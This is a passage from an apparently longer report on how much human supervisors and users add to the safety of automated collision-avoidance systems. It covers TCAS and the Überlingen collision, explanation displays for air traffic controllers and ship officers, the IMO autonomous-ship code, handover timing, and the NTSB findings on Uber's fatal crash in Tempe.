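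The calculation simplifies in three ways. It assumes every pilot either complies fully or does nothing, whereas many respond weakly. It leaves out pilots who go the wrong way, which can be worse than having no system. It also treats pilots as equally likely to ignore an advisory in safe and dangerous encounters.

The last assumption can change the result. If pilots mostly ignore advisories when they can see that there is no danger, only 5% might ignore them in dangerous encounters, and the average risk ratio would be about 0.17. If surprise or confusion makes pilots less likely to respond in dangerous encounters, 40% might not respond, and the ratio would be 0.475. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations can underestimate collision risk if they treat all encounters alike.

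When both aircraft have TCAS and one pilot does not respond, the risk rises about sixfold in the American simulations described earlier. Kuchar and Drumm used a model of European traffic and found a more than tenfold rise, from a risk ratio of 0.02 to 0.23.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

The Überlingen collision shows what can happen when a pilot receives two conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 ft. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the DHL crew received one to descend.

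The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

Either instruction might have worked on its own, but combining them was dangerous. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the DHL crew had received no advisory and stayed level, the Russian aircraft could have passed below. The Russian crew could not have worked out the risk from the spoken "climb" alone, because it does not indicate whether the other aircraft has also received an advisory.

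When an advisory contradicts the controller's instructions, procedures now give the advisory priority. According to Katz and colleagues, once a controller learns that an aircraft is responding to an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others. IATA guidance requires pilots to report immediately any advisory that requires them to depart from the controller's instruction. They return to their assigned altitude when TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

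The advisory takes priority because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres automatically, updates its information every second, and may have more accurate information about their distance and altitude than the controller does. The rule for controllers would not be enough on its own, because it applies only after the pilot has reported the advisory. At Überlingen, the advisory came while the controller was still speaking, so no report could have stopped him from giving the instruction.

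The accident also showed why TCAS version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory. TCAS on the Russian aircraft calculated future separation as if the crew were climbing, and it did not reverse the advisory because this calculation showed enough separation until the last few seconds. The correction made TCAS check how the aircraft was actually moving. In simulations of similar encounters, the correction increased vertical separation in 92% of the cases it affected. It prevented near mid-air collisions in 22% of those cases and caused them in 2%.

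Developers of a learned system face the same problem. If every simulated pilot in the training data complies, the network may give poor advice when a real pilot does not.

### Is a pilot who must obey still deciding?

Kuchar and Drumm write that pilots are "ultimately responsible for deciding on the correct course of action". TCAS has no information about storms, aircraft without transponders or what the controller has said, which is a major reason authorities certified it only to give advice. Pilots learn to follow that advice unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

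In most encounters, the airline and the regulator have already made the main decision by requiring pilots to comply. The pilot recognises the advisory, checks for an obvious reason to refuse it and flies the manoeuvre. This is still a form of human control, but it is weaker than what pilots' organisations ask for when they say humans should remain the only decision-makers.

Giving pilots more freedom to refuse advisories could make flying less safe. Suppose 1% of advisories are wrong, and pilots who judge each one catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 encounters, they would avoid 50 wrong manoeuvres and reject 495 correct ones. Unless a wrong manoeuvre is at least about ten times as harmful as a rejected correct one, the pilots' judgement increases the risk. These numbers are made up, but a developer could estimate the real ones in a flight simulator.

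A developer should not count the pilot as a reliable check on a learned system's advice, because training pilots to comply quickly with correct advisories will also make them comply quickly with wrong ones. A network that advises a pilot who has only seconds to respond therefore needs almost as much evidence as one that flies the manoeuvre itself.

Aircraft manufacturers have started to help pilots comply with advisories. Airbus offers one function that does this through the autopilot and flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer), and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilot becomes a supervisor, even though the advice is the same.

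### Controllers have time to compare solutions

Air traffic controllers work at an earlier layer of protection, where they normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. A machine-learning system could warn a controller that two aircraft will come too close in several minutes and suggest turning one of them. The controller has time to check the suggestion. Often more than one solution is safe, so the controller may prefer to turn the other aircraft or change its altitude.

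An explanation can answer a specific question, such as "why turn this aircraft instead of climbing that one?" *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management* calls this a contrastive explanation. If the designer can predict which alternative the controller has in mind, the system only needs to show how the two options differ. It might show that a climb would create a conflict with a third aircraft, without listing everything that influenced the suggestion.

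The same paper notes that people usually explain things through conversation, which may not be possible when time is short. A controller handling a busy approach cannot question the system about every suggestion, so the display has to show the most useful facts by default and give further detail on request.

MAHALO, a European research project, studied two ways to make machine-learned solutions more acceptable to controllers. The first, conformity, means that the solution resembles what that particular controller would have done. The second, transparency, means that the display shows more about the solution and how the system reached it. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues include MAHALO among the projects that explored AI support for controllers' decisions.

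It makes sense to vary conformity and transparency separately because they could affect acceptance for different reasons. A controller may accept a familiar solution quickly because it needs little checking. But a system trained to imitate that controller could also copy their mistakes, which the controller would then find hard to notice. Transparency could help a controller accept an unfamiliar solution that is better than their own, but it could also add to their workload. At 30 suggestions an hour, spending 20 seconds reading each explanation would take ten minutes of that hour.

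The acceptance rate is not enough to judge either approach. Suppose a trial includes 90 good suggestions and 10 bad ones. Controllers accept all 100 with one display, but with another they accept 85 of the good suggestions and two of the bad ones. The second display has a lower acceptance rate, at 87%, but the controllers' trust is much better calibrated. A trial that includes only good suggestions could not reveal this difference.

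Explanations can also mislead. *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management* points out that people judge an explanation less by its truth than by its simplicity and its fit with what they already believe. Asking controllers whether they liked an explanation is therefore a weak test. The paper suggests measuring whether users can predict what the system will do, know when to intervene, find its errors and make better decisions.

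Newer European projects, including JARVIS, DARWIN and LOKI, are developing tools to reduce controllers' workload and automate routine tasks. Lanzi and colleagues argue that operators need to see clear reasoning to trust such tools and make well-founded decisions. Showing that reasoning is more realistic for a controller planning several minutes ahead than for a pilot responding to an advisory.

### What evidence a recommending system needs

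A developer first has to show that the advice arrives early enough for its users to act on it. Kuchar and Drumm simulated remote pilots following TCAS advisories on Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft. The risk ratio rose sharply when the total delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With longer delays, a collision could be more likely with TCAS than without it. The evidence therefore has to cover slow responses and communication delays as well as the average response.

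The developer also needs to measure false alarms in the traffic where the system will operate. The number of advisories can vary greatly from place to place even with similar equipment, as it did between Boston and Europe, so a low rate in one region would not show that pilots in another will trust the system. For a controller's tool, the equivalent measure is how often it suggests a solution to a conflict that would not have happened.

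The developer has to measure compliance in trials with typical users, including some in which they are busy, surprised or receiving conflicting instructions. Lanzi and colleagues explain that standard safety assessment methods, such as fault trees, work poorly for human performance because they cannot adequately represent how people and systems affect each other over time. The developer should then use the measured responses to calculate the risk ratio. Results for TCAS may not apply to a learned system that gives different advice, such as a turn combined with a climb.

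Users must also be able to tell when the system cannot advise them. In two weeks of European radar data covering 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights on which TCAS was set to give traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. They think most of these crews had selected the wrong setting. The display still shows nearby aircraft in this mode, so a crew may not notice that part of their protection is missing. A learned system could fail in a similar way if it stopped giving advice outside its operational design domain but left the rest of the display unchanged.

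If users have time to consider explanations, the developer should show that the explanations help them reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Pilots who have only seconds to respond can study the explanations in training instead, and investigators can examine them after the flight.

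## What does a person who only supervises need?

A supervised system carries out its plan unless the supervisor stops it, whereas a system that only recommends manoeuvres waits for a person to act. Supervisors need to notice a bad manoeuvre early enough to override it, but they do not have to find a good one themselves. Researchers have studied this role most directly on ships, where an encounter can last a quarter of an hour. The supervisor may be an officer on the bridge or an operator in a control centre ashore.

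### What the officer has to check

Ships avoid each other under the COLREGs, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which date from 1972. What a ship has to do depends on how it meets the other one. For two motor vessels in sight of each other, the main rules are:

- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard (right).
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids passing in front of the other if it can.
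- **Overtaking:** the ship that is overtaking gives way.

When one ship has to give way, the other "stands on", meaning it keeps its course and speed. If the first ship fails to act, the second may manoeuvre, and it must do so once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

A computer can check a plan against these rules, but a plan that passes may still be poor. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rules generally cover only two ships at a time. The rules also require "good seamanship", so what happens in practice depends partly on the officer's preferences. In busy traffic, a ship may have to stand on for one vessel and give way to another at once. Murray and colleagues think it highly unlikely that any automated system could handle every such situation, so the officer needs more than a message that the plan complies with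 the rules.

DNV, a Norwegian company that approves ships, employed two of the researchers who worked out what else to show. In their design, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, sorted the information into three layers on a radar screen:

1. **The decision.** A line shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of six minutes. Labels give the current and next course and speed, and whether the ship intends to give way.
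2. **The analysis.** The screen highlights the vessels that affect the plan, with the one on a collision course in red. It labels the type of encounter and shows where the ship has room to manoeuvre.
3. **The inputs.** Every vessel that the system has detected gets a marker, and a table shows whether the sensors are working.

The decision comes first because a supervisor's most basic need is to know whether the system will avoid the collision. The other two layers are for a supervisor who wants to know why the system chose that plan. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload people.

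### One crossing on three displays

Suppose two cargo ships are each moving at 12 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a minute. The officer's ship is heading north. The other ship is 5.1 nautical miles away, 45° to the right of the bow, and heading west. If neither changes course, they will collide in 18 minutes. The other ship is on the starboard side of the officer's ship, so the officer's ship must give way. Its collision avoidance system plans to turn 30° to the right in three minutes.

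When two ships cross at right angles with the same speed v, and one turns right by an angle θ at a time T before the collision, they pass each other at a distance of:

D = v × T × (1 + sin θ − cos θ) / √(2 + 2 sin θ)

This leaves out the time the ship takes to turn. With v = 0.2, T = 15 minutes and θ = 30°, the distance is 1.1 nautical miles, and the officer's ship passes behind the other. A 30° turn to the left would give the same distance, but the officer's ship would cross in front.

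The officer could see any of the following:

| Display | What the officer sees | What the officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The other ship on radar, always in the same direction. After three minutes, the officer's ship starts to turn right. | That the ships are on a collision course and, later, that the turn has started |
| Planned track | "Give way. Now: course 000°, 12 knots. In 3 min: course 030°, 12 knots." A line bends right and passes behind the other ship. | The direction, size and timing of the turn |
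| Planned track with a contrastive explanation | The same, plus: "Closest distance 1.1 nautical miles, instead of 0 on the original route" and "A left turn would break Rule 15 (crossing)." | The main reason for rejecting each alternative |

Without an explanation, the officer cannot tell during the first three minutes whether the system is waiting to turn or has missed the other ship. The officer might take over unnecessarily, or wait for a turn that never comes. The planned track removes most of this uncertainty, and in an encounter this simple it may be all an experienced officer needs.

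The third display adds a contrastive explanation, the kind that could also help air traffic controllers compare solutions. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed a way to compute such explanations from a conventional planner. The planner contains no neural network. It tries different changes of course and speed, predicts where each would lead, and gives each one a cost:

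φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Here S is the traffic situation, τ is a possible track, and each f is a separate penalty, such as for collision risk, breaking the COLREGs or leaving the planned course. The planner chooses the track τ* with the lowest total penalty and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

The explanation program then compares this track with two others. One is the original route. The other is the cheapest track with some feature that an officer might have in mind, such as a left turn or a lower speed. For each alternative τ′, the program finds the cost on which the chosen track has the biggest advantage:

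f_exp = arg max over f of [ f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*) ]

Made-up costs for the crossing show how this works:

| Cost | Turn right 30° (the plan) | Keep course | Turn left 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Leaving the planned course | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 140 | 55 |

The plan's biggest advantage over keeping course is 95 points on collision risk, and its biggest advantage over turning left is 40 points on the COLREGs. An officer could do little with these numbers, so the program replaces them with something familiar. It gives the closest distance between the ships for collision risk and the number of the rule for the COLREGs, and puts these into a prewritten sentence.

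This method can only produce reasons in favour of the plan. Keeping course is better on one cost in the table, because the ship stays on its route, but the explanation leaves that out. The omission matters little when the plan is good, but a supervisor's job is to find bad plans, and the method explains those just as favourably.

Suppose a small fishing boat lies on the new track and the system has not detected it. The two sentences on the display would stay the same, even though the turn leads towards the boat. The layer that shows the system's inputs would be more useful, because the boat would be the only vessel on the radar without a marker. An officer on the bridge might also see the boat through the window, but an operator ashore would need radar or camera images that have not passed through the same detector.

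The method also needs a planner with separate costs that people can understand. A policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs an action without these costs, so its developer would have to find another way to compare alternatives. For neural networks that detect ships in camera images, Murray and colleagues describe heat maps that show which parts of the image influenced the result. An operator could use one to see that the network had reacted to a ship's wake instead of its hull. Murray and colleagues warn that such explanations may make things worse if operators do not understand them.

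### Did navigators understand more?

For their experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations with head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, in open water and near land. In half of them, obstacles limited where the ship could go. Two independent navigators spent a day and a half checking that the situations were realistic, and another two reviewed the displays.

Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports an experiment that measured the situation awareness, mental workload and task performance of 34 navigators. Situation awareness means noticing what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but had no measurable effect on workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision.

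This is the strongest evidence among the studies described here because it concerns what navigators understood and did, not only whether they liked the display. Thirty-four navigators is a reasonable sample for an experiment with qualified professionals, although the experiment could have missed a small effect on workload. The situations were simpler than real traffic in some ways. The ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and the researchers left out bad weather and technical failures. These are conditions in which a supervisor is especially likely to have to step in.

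Simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators gave a more mixed result. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested layers with labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict the situation, but the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness. Participants also showed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is a serious problem in a supervisor because a passive supervisor lets bad plans through.

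A system can also be transparent by showing how confident it is. In *When Transparency Fails*, people steered a simulated ship with advice from an aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. Some of the advice came with a confidence score that reflected how difficult the encounter was. People who followed the advice passed other ships at a safer distance, but showing the score did not change how often they followed the advice or how safe their manoeuvres were.

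The task was simple and participants chose the manoeuvre themselves, so supervisors might respond differently. Still, a low score is only a reason for an officer to be careful, whereas a missing marker on a fishing boat also gives a clue to what might be wrong.

### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations on four experienced officers who held, or had held, senior deck certificates. Each officer watched four videos of encounters. The screen showed the planned track, the original route and one alternative, together with the explanations and a table of nearby vessels. The officers then accepted or declined the plan.

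All four officers accepted the plan in both encounters with a single ship. When two ships approached head-on, three of the four declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and then make a manoeuvre that would have broken one of the COLREGs. One officer also declined the plan in an encounter with two crossing ships. Overall, the officers accepted 12 of the 16 plans.

These figures do not show whether the explanations led to better decisions, because every officer saw the explanations and there was no comparison group. The study also did not establish whether the plans that officers declined were bad. The explanation may have failed to convince three experienced people that a plan was sound, or they may have been right to reject a poor plan despite a favourable explanation.

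The officers also filled in a questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 10. They found the explanations useful for understanding the system's reasoning and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a plan. Jose and colleagues suggest this may be because the display lacked details that navigators normally have, such as electronic charts, radar plotting tools and camera images.

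The ratings also suggested that explanations add to the workload. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the track was clear enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues did not measure reaction times, and the officers could pause and rewind the videos. The researchers suggest showing explanations only on request or in complex encounters. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

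These ratings measure the officers' satisfaction and how well they felt they understood the system. Nobody asked them to predict what the system would do next, which would have tested that understanding. Four officers are also too few to represent the profession. Even if they had been chosen at random and all four had liked the explanations, that result would show with 95% confidence only that more than about 47% of officers would like them. Jose and colleagues add that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

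The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat that could reach 34 knots, and the system knew the exact position of every other vessel. One officer thought explanations would be more valuable on large ships, where a slow response to the helm makes the choice of manoeuvre more important.

The officers' role also differed slightly from supervision. They had to accept each plan before the ship carried it out, so they made the decision, although the system would steer. They knew that each video would require a decision. A supervisor on a long, quiet watch has no such prompt and may not be looking at the screen when a bad plan appears.

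### What seafarers think of an assistant

A larger study, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, September 2026), used an online survey to ask seafarers what they thought of an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. About half of the 66 people who completed it were captains or officers of the watch (the officers in charge of navigation during a shift). The rest included pilots and students.

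Participants saw still images of two situations, one simple and one with several ships, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. They first described what they would do, then saw the assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers without a working AI, and all of the answers were correct.

Participants rated statements about the assistant on a five-point scale. They generally disagreed with negative statements, such as that it was deceptive, and were typically neutral about positive ones. Trust was almost the same in both situations, with no clear difference by age or experience. Most participants said that they could understand the assistant's output and that it had not changed what they intended to do.

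That last answer is hard to interpret because participants had little reason to change their own decisions, which were mostly correct. The assistant was never wrong, so the survey could not show whether people would notice a bad suggestion or trust the assistant less after one.

In written comments, some participants thought the assistant could give young officers confidence or free up time to look more closely at the situation. Others feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Participants also worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and series of encounters in which each manoeuvre affects the next.

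These are opinions about an assistant that nobody had used. About 60% of the 166 people who opened the survey did not finish it, so those who did may not be typical. But the concern about lost skills matters especially for supervision, because an officer who has rarely had to plan a manoeuvre may find it harder to recognise a bad one.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) applies to cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory.

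The Code covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even if they have a crew on board. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* quotes an advanced draft that defines a ship as autonomous if its systems were designed, and have been proved, to work without human assistance. A ship could therefore meet the definition with an officer watching from the bridge.

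The Code asks different things of the people and the system:

- **The master** keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore, as MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports.
- **Remote operators** work from control centres that the Code treats as part of the ship's safety arrangements. The draft listed by Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* has chapters on remote operations, alert management, and manning, training and watchkeeping.
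- **The system** must make the ship as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. MarineLink says that the Code emphasises risk assessment, robust design and cybersecurity.

Ships that follow the Code must still comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and with other mandatory IMO rules, including the COLREGs. The problem of interpreting "good seamanship" therefore remains.

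The Code is goal-based, so it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves designers some freedom in how to achieve it. This suits a technology that is still changing, but it leaves more to the judgment of the authority that assesses each design. Making the master responsible at all times does not guarantee that the master can intervene. A master ashore who learns of a bad plan too late is in the same position as the drone pilot who remains accountable under EASA's Level 2.

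The IMO plans to use the voluntary period to gain experience. A working group will start planning this phase in December 2026, and work on a mandatory version of the code should follow in 2028. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the deadline for adopting the mandatory version and 1 January 2032 as the date it would enter into force.

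### What a classification society looks for

Classification societies such as DNV set technical standards for ships and check that each ship meets them. DNV's guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which Murray and colleagues described in 2022, largely follows an earlier IMO procedure for approving unconventional designs, as do the guidelines of the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the French society Bureau Veritas. The developer systematically assesses the risks of the planned operation and the equipment, and has to show that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one.

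At that time, the guidelines did not deal with AI in detail. DNV also had a framework for checking models that learn from data, but Murray and colleagues found that nothing connected it to the approval of autonomous ships. A developer still had to verify that the system could handle all relevant situations, but had little guidance on how to do this for a neural network.

Murray and colleagues consider such a guarantee infeasible for machine learning. A network's performance depends on its training data, and public collections of ship images are scarce. Like EASA, they rule out approving systems that continue to learn in service.

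### Can a system just call for help?

Murray and colleagues propose that a system could be approved without being able to handle every situation, if it could recognise the ones it cannot handle and alert a person in time. Its developer would declare an operational envelope, similar to an operational design domain, that describes what the automation must manage alone. When the risk became too high or a network too uncertain, the system would hand control to an operator. If the handover failed, the ship would go into a safer state, for example by slowing down.

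In the proposal by Murray and colleagues, the operator would wait for an alert, much as a captain relies on the officer of the watch to call when a situation becomes difficult. They do not expect an operator to stay alert through hours of uneventful sailing and then quickly notice that something is wrong. Jirak and colleagues started their survey from a failure of this arrangement, asking participants to imagine being a captain whose officer had called too late, when another ship was already close.

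A system can easily recognise some limits. Ordinary rules can trigger an alert when visibility drops, a sensor fails or more than two ships are involved. Murray and colleagues think a rule-based system would probably be best for this.

A neural network's own errors are harder to recognise. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times and leaves out a different random part of the network each time. If every run gives an object a 90% to 94% chance of being a ship, the prediction is fairly certain. If the results range from 20% to 90%, the system should alert the operator. But if every run misses a small fishing boat, the results agree and the system does not alert the operator.

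The proposal therefore requires the developer to show that the system almost never fails to detect a situation beyond its limits, rather than that it can handle every situation. This is also difficult to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 situations beyond its limits, the developer would need about 3,000 independent examples with no misses. Realistic examples would be difficult to find, since the most dangerous ones may be those that nobody has thought of.

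The alert must also leave enough time. The minimum warning is:

warning needed = time for the person to take over + time to turn + time the ship needs on its new course

In the crossing example, suppose the system cannot select an action and the officer has to take over. The officer wants to pass at least one nautical mile from the other ship and is willing to turn 60°. By the earlier formula, the ship must be on its new course about seven minutes before the collision would have happened. If the turn takes two minutes, the officer has to start it about nine minutes before.

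| Alert, before the collision | Time for the officer to take over |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 9 minutes | None |

Nine minutes should be enough for an officer on the bridge who has been following the traffic. Three minutes may be too short for an operator ashore who has to find out which ship the alert came from, what is around it and why the system can no longer handle the situation. Seeing the planned track and the highlighted vessels could help the operator work this out faster, but the system may have no plan to show at that point.

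If the alert comes too late, the officer can still accept a smaller passing distance. To pass half a nautical mile away with the same turn, the ship must start turning five and a half minutes before the collision would happen, which gives the officer three and a half more minutes. The smaller distance might be acceptable in calm, open water, but it leaves less room for another mistake.

A developer could lower the threshold for calling the operator so that alerts come earlier, but this would also produce more alerts in situations the system could have handled. Murray and colleagues say such calls should be kept to a minimum. Frequent unnecessary alerts could also make operators slower to respond, as unnecessary advisories can with pilots.

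Murray and colleagues call for a "timely and effective" handover but give no figure for how long one takes. A developer would have to measure it with operators who do not know when an alert will come. The timing should run from the alert until the operator has made a suitable manoeuvre, rather than stopping when they press a button to take control. The test should also include the operator's other ships. If an operator spends ten minutes dealing with one ship, an alert from a second ship 18 minutes before a collision would be too late for the manoeuvre in the example.

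## How much safety does a human supervisor add?

A system that a person can override needs less proof of safety only if that person prevents more accidents than they cause, but developers and regulators often assume that the ability to override is enough. How much less proof the system needs depends on how many of its errors the person catches.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

A supervised system can have an accident because the machine makes an error and the supervisor misses it. It can also have one because the machine acts correctly and the supervisor wrongly overrides it. Adding the two gives:

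accidents per encounter = p(1 − c) + (1 − p) × w × h

Here p is the share of encounters in which the machine makes an error that would cause an accident, and c is the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects. The supervisor also overrides a share w of the machine's correct actions, and a share h of those overrides end in an accident. With no supervisor, the accident rate is p.

Suppose the machine errs in 1 encounter in 1,000, the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, and every uncaught error or wrong override ends in an accident. The supervisor then prevents 9 accidents per 10,000 encounters, so supervision makes the system safer only if the supervisor wrongly overrides fewer than about 9 in 10,000 of the machine's correct actions. If the supervisor catches only 10% of the errors, the limit falls to about 1 in 10,000.

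| Supervisor | Missed errors per million encounters | Wrong overrides | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catches 90% | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Catches 90% | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Catches 10% | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |

A supervisor who wrongly overrides the system 400 times per million encounters halves the number of accidents if they catch 90% of its errors, but raises it by 30% if they catch 10%.

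Assuming that every wrong override causes an accident is too pessimistic for cars, because braking for no reason usually doesn't cause one. If only 1 wrong override in 100 caused an accident, a supervisor who caught 90% of errors could override up to 9% of correct actions and still prevent more accidents than they caused. In the air, going against a correct system can be much more dangerous, as it was at Überlingen.

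The same numbers can be used to work out how much testing a supervisor replaces. Suppose an authority accepts one accident per 10,000 encounters, and the supervisor never overrides a correct decision. Without a supervisor, the developer needs about 30,000 test encounters without an error to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. A supervisor who catches 90% of errors reduces that to 3,000, but one who catches 10% reduces it only to 27,000. A developer who assumed 90% when the real figure was 10% would therefore do only a ninth of the necessary testing.

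### Why supervisors miss errors

Supervisors often have too little time to intervene. Many airline pilots in EUROCONTROL's radar study had not fully followed a spoken advisory after eight seconds, while a supervisor may have to notice the problem without being told what to do.

Attention also fades when nothing happens. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on this and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Researchers have found the problem in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect fewer failures when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A driver who has ten encounters a day with the machine in the example would see an error about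 once every 100 days.

Over-reliance is slightly different, because the supervisor comes to believe that watching is unnecessary. The NTSB named driver inattention and over-reliance among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both cars had "Level 2" automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch constantly. This road-vehicle scale is separate from EASA's levels. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle-testing company Thatcham Research, says in WardsAuto's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands* that it is difficult to come "back into the loop" after a long period of reduced engagement.

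A driver and a machine can both miss the same hazard, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from the driver and the camera. Suppose a car makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious to the driver and 20 are hidden from both. If the driver catches 95% of the obvious errors and 5% of the hidden ones, the overall catch rate is 77%. If engineers then remove 60 of the obvious errors, an equally good driver catches only 20 of the remaining 40, or 50%. The car makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that nobody catches falls only from 23 to 20.

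### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel, and her main job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The data that the NTSB recovered show what the system and the operator were doing in the last six seconds.

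| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
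| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept losing track of her movement across the road.

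Uber had deliberately limited emergency braking. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real or to let the operator take over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

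A rough calculation shows how much these limits mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 metres left. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. With the full braking that police measured for this car and road, it would have needed about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see the pedestrian, so this was not an error that deceived both the person and the machine.

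About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One successful takeover proves little, but it shows why a catch rate measured with alerts does not apply to errors that occur without an alert.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

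Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and direction. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and all 20 variations came from one crash, so the results do not give a general success rate. But Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

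Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators, Volvo's braking system switched on, and a camera that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### Does supervised driving reduce crashes?

Many new cars steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States showing that automatic emergency braking is effective, but that combining adaptive cruise control with lane keeping does not significantly reduce crashes. Emergency braking acts as a backup for a person who is driving, whereas the combined system relies on the person to step in when it fails.

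A more capable system reached European roads in April 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to intervene. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) reports that sensors monitor the driver's eyes and the system gives increasingly strong warnings and can temporarily disable itself.

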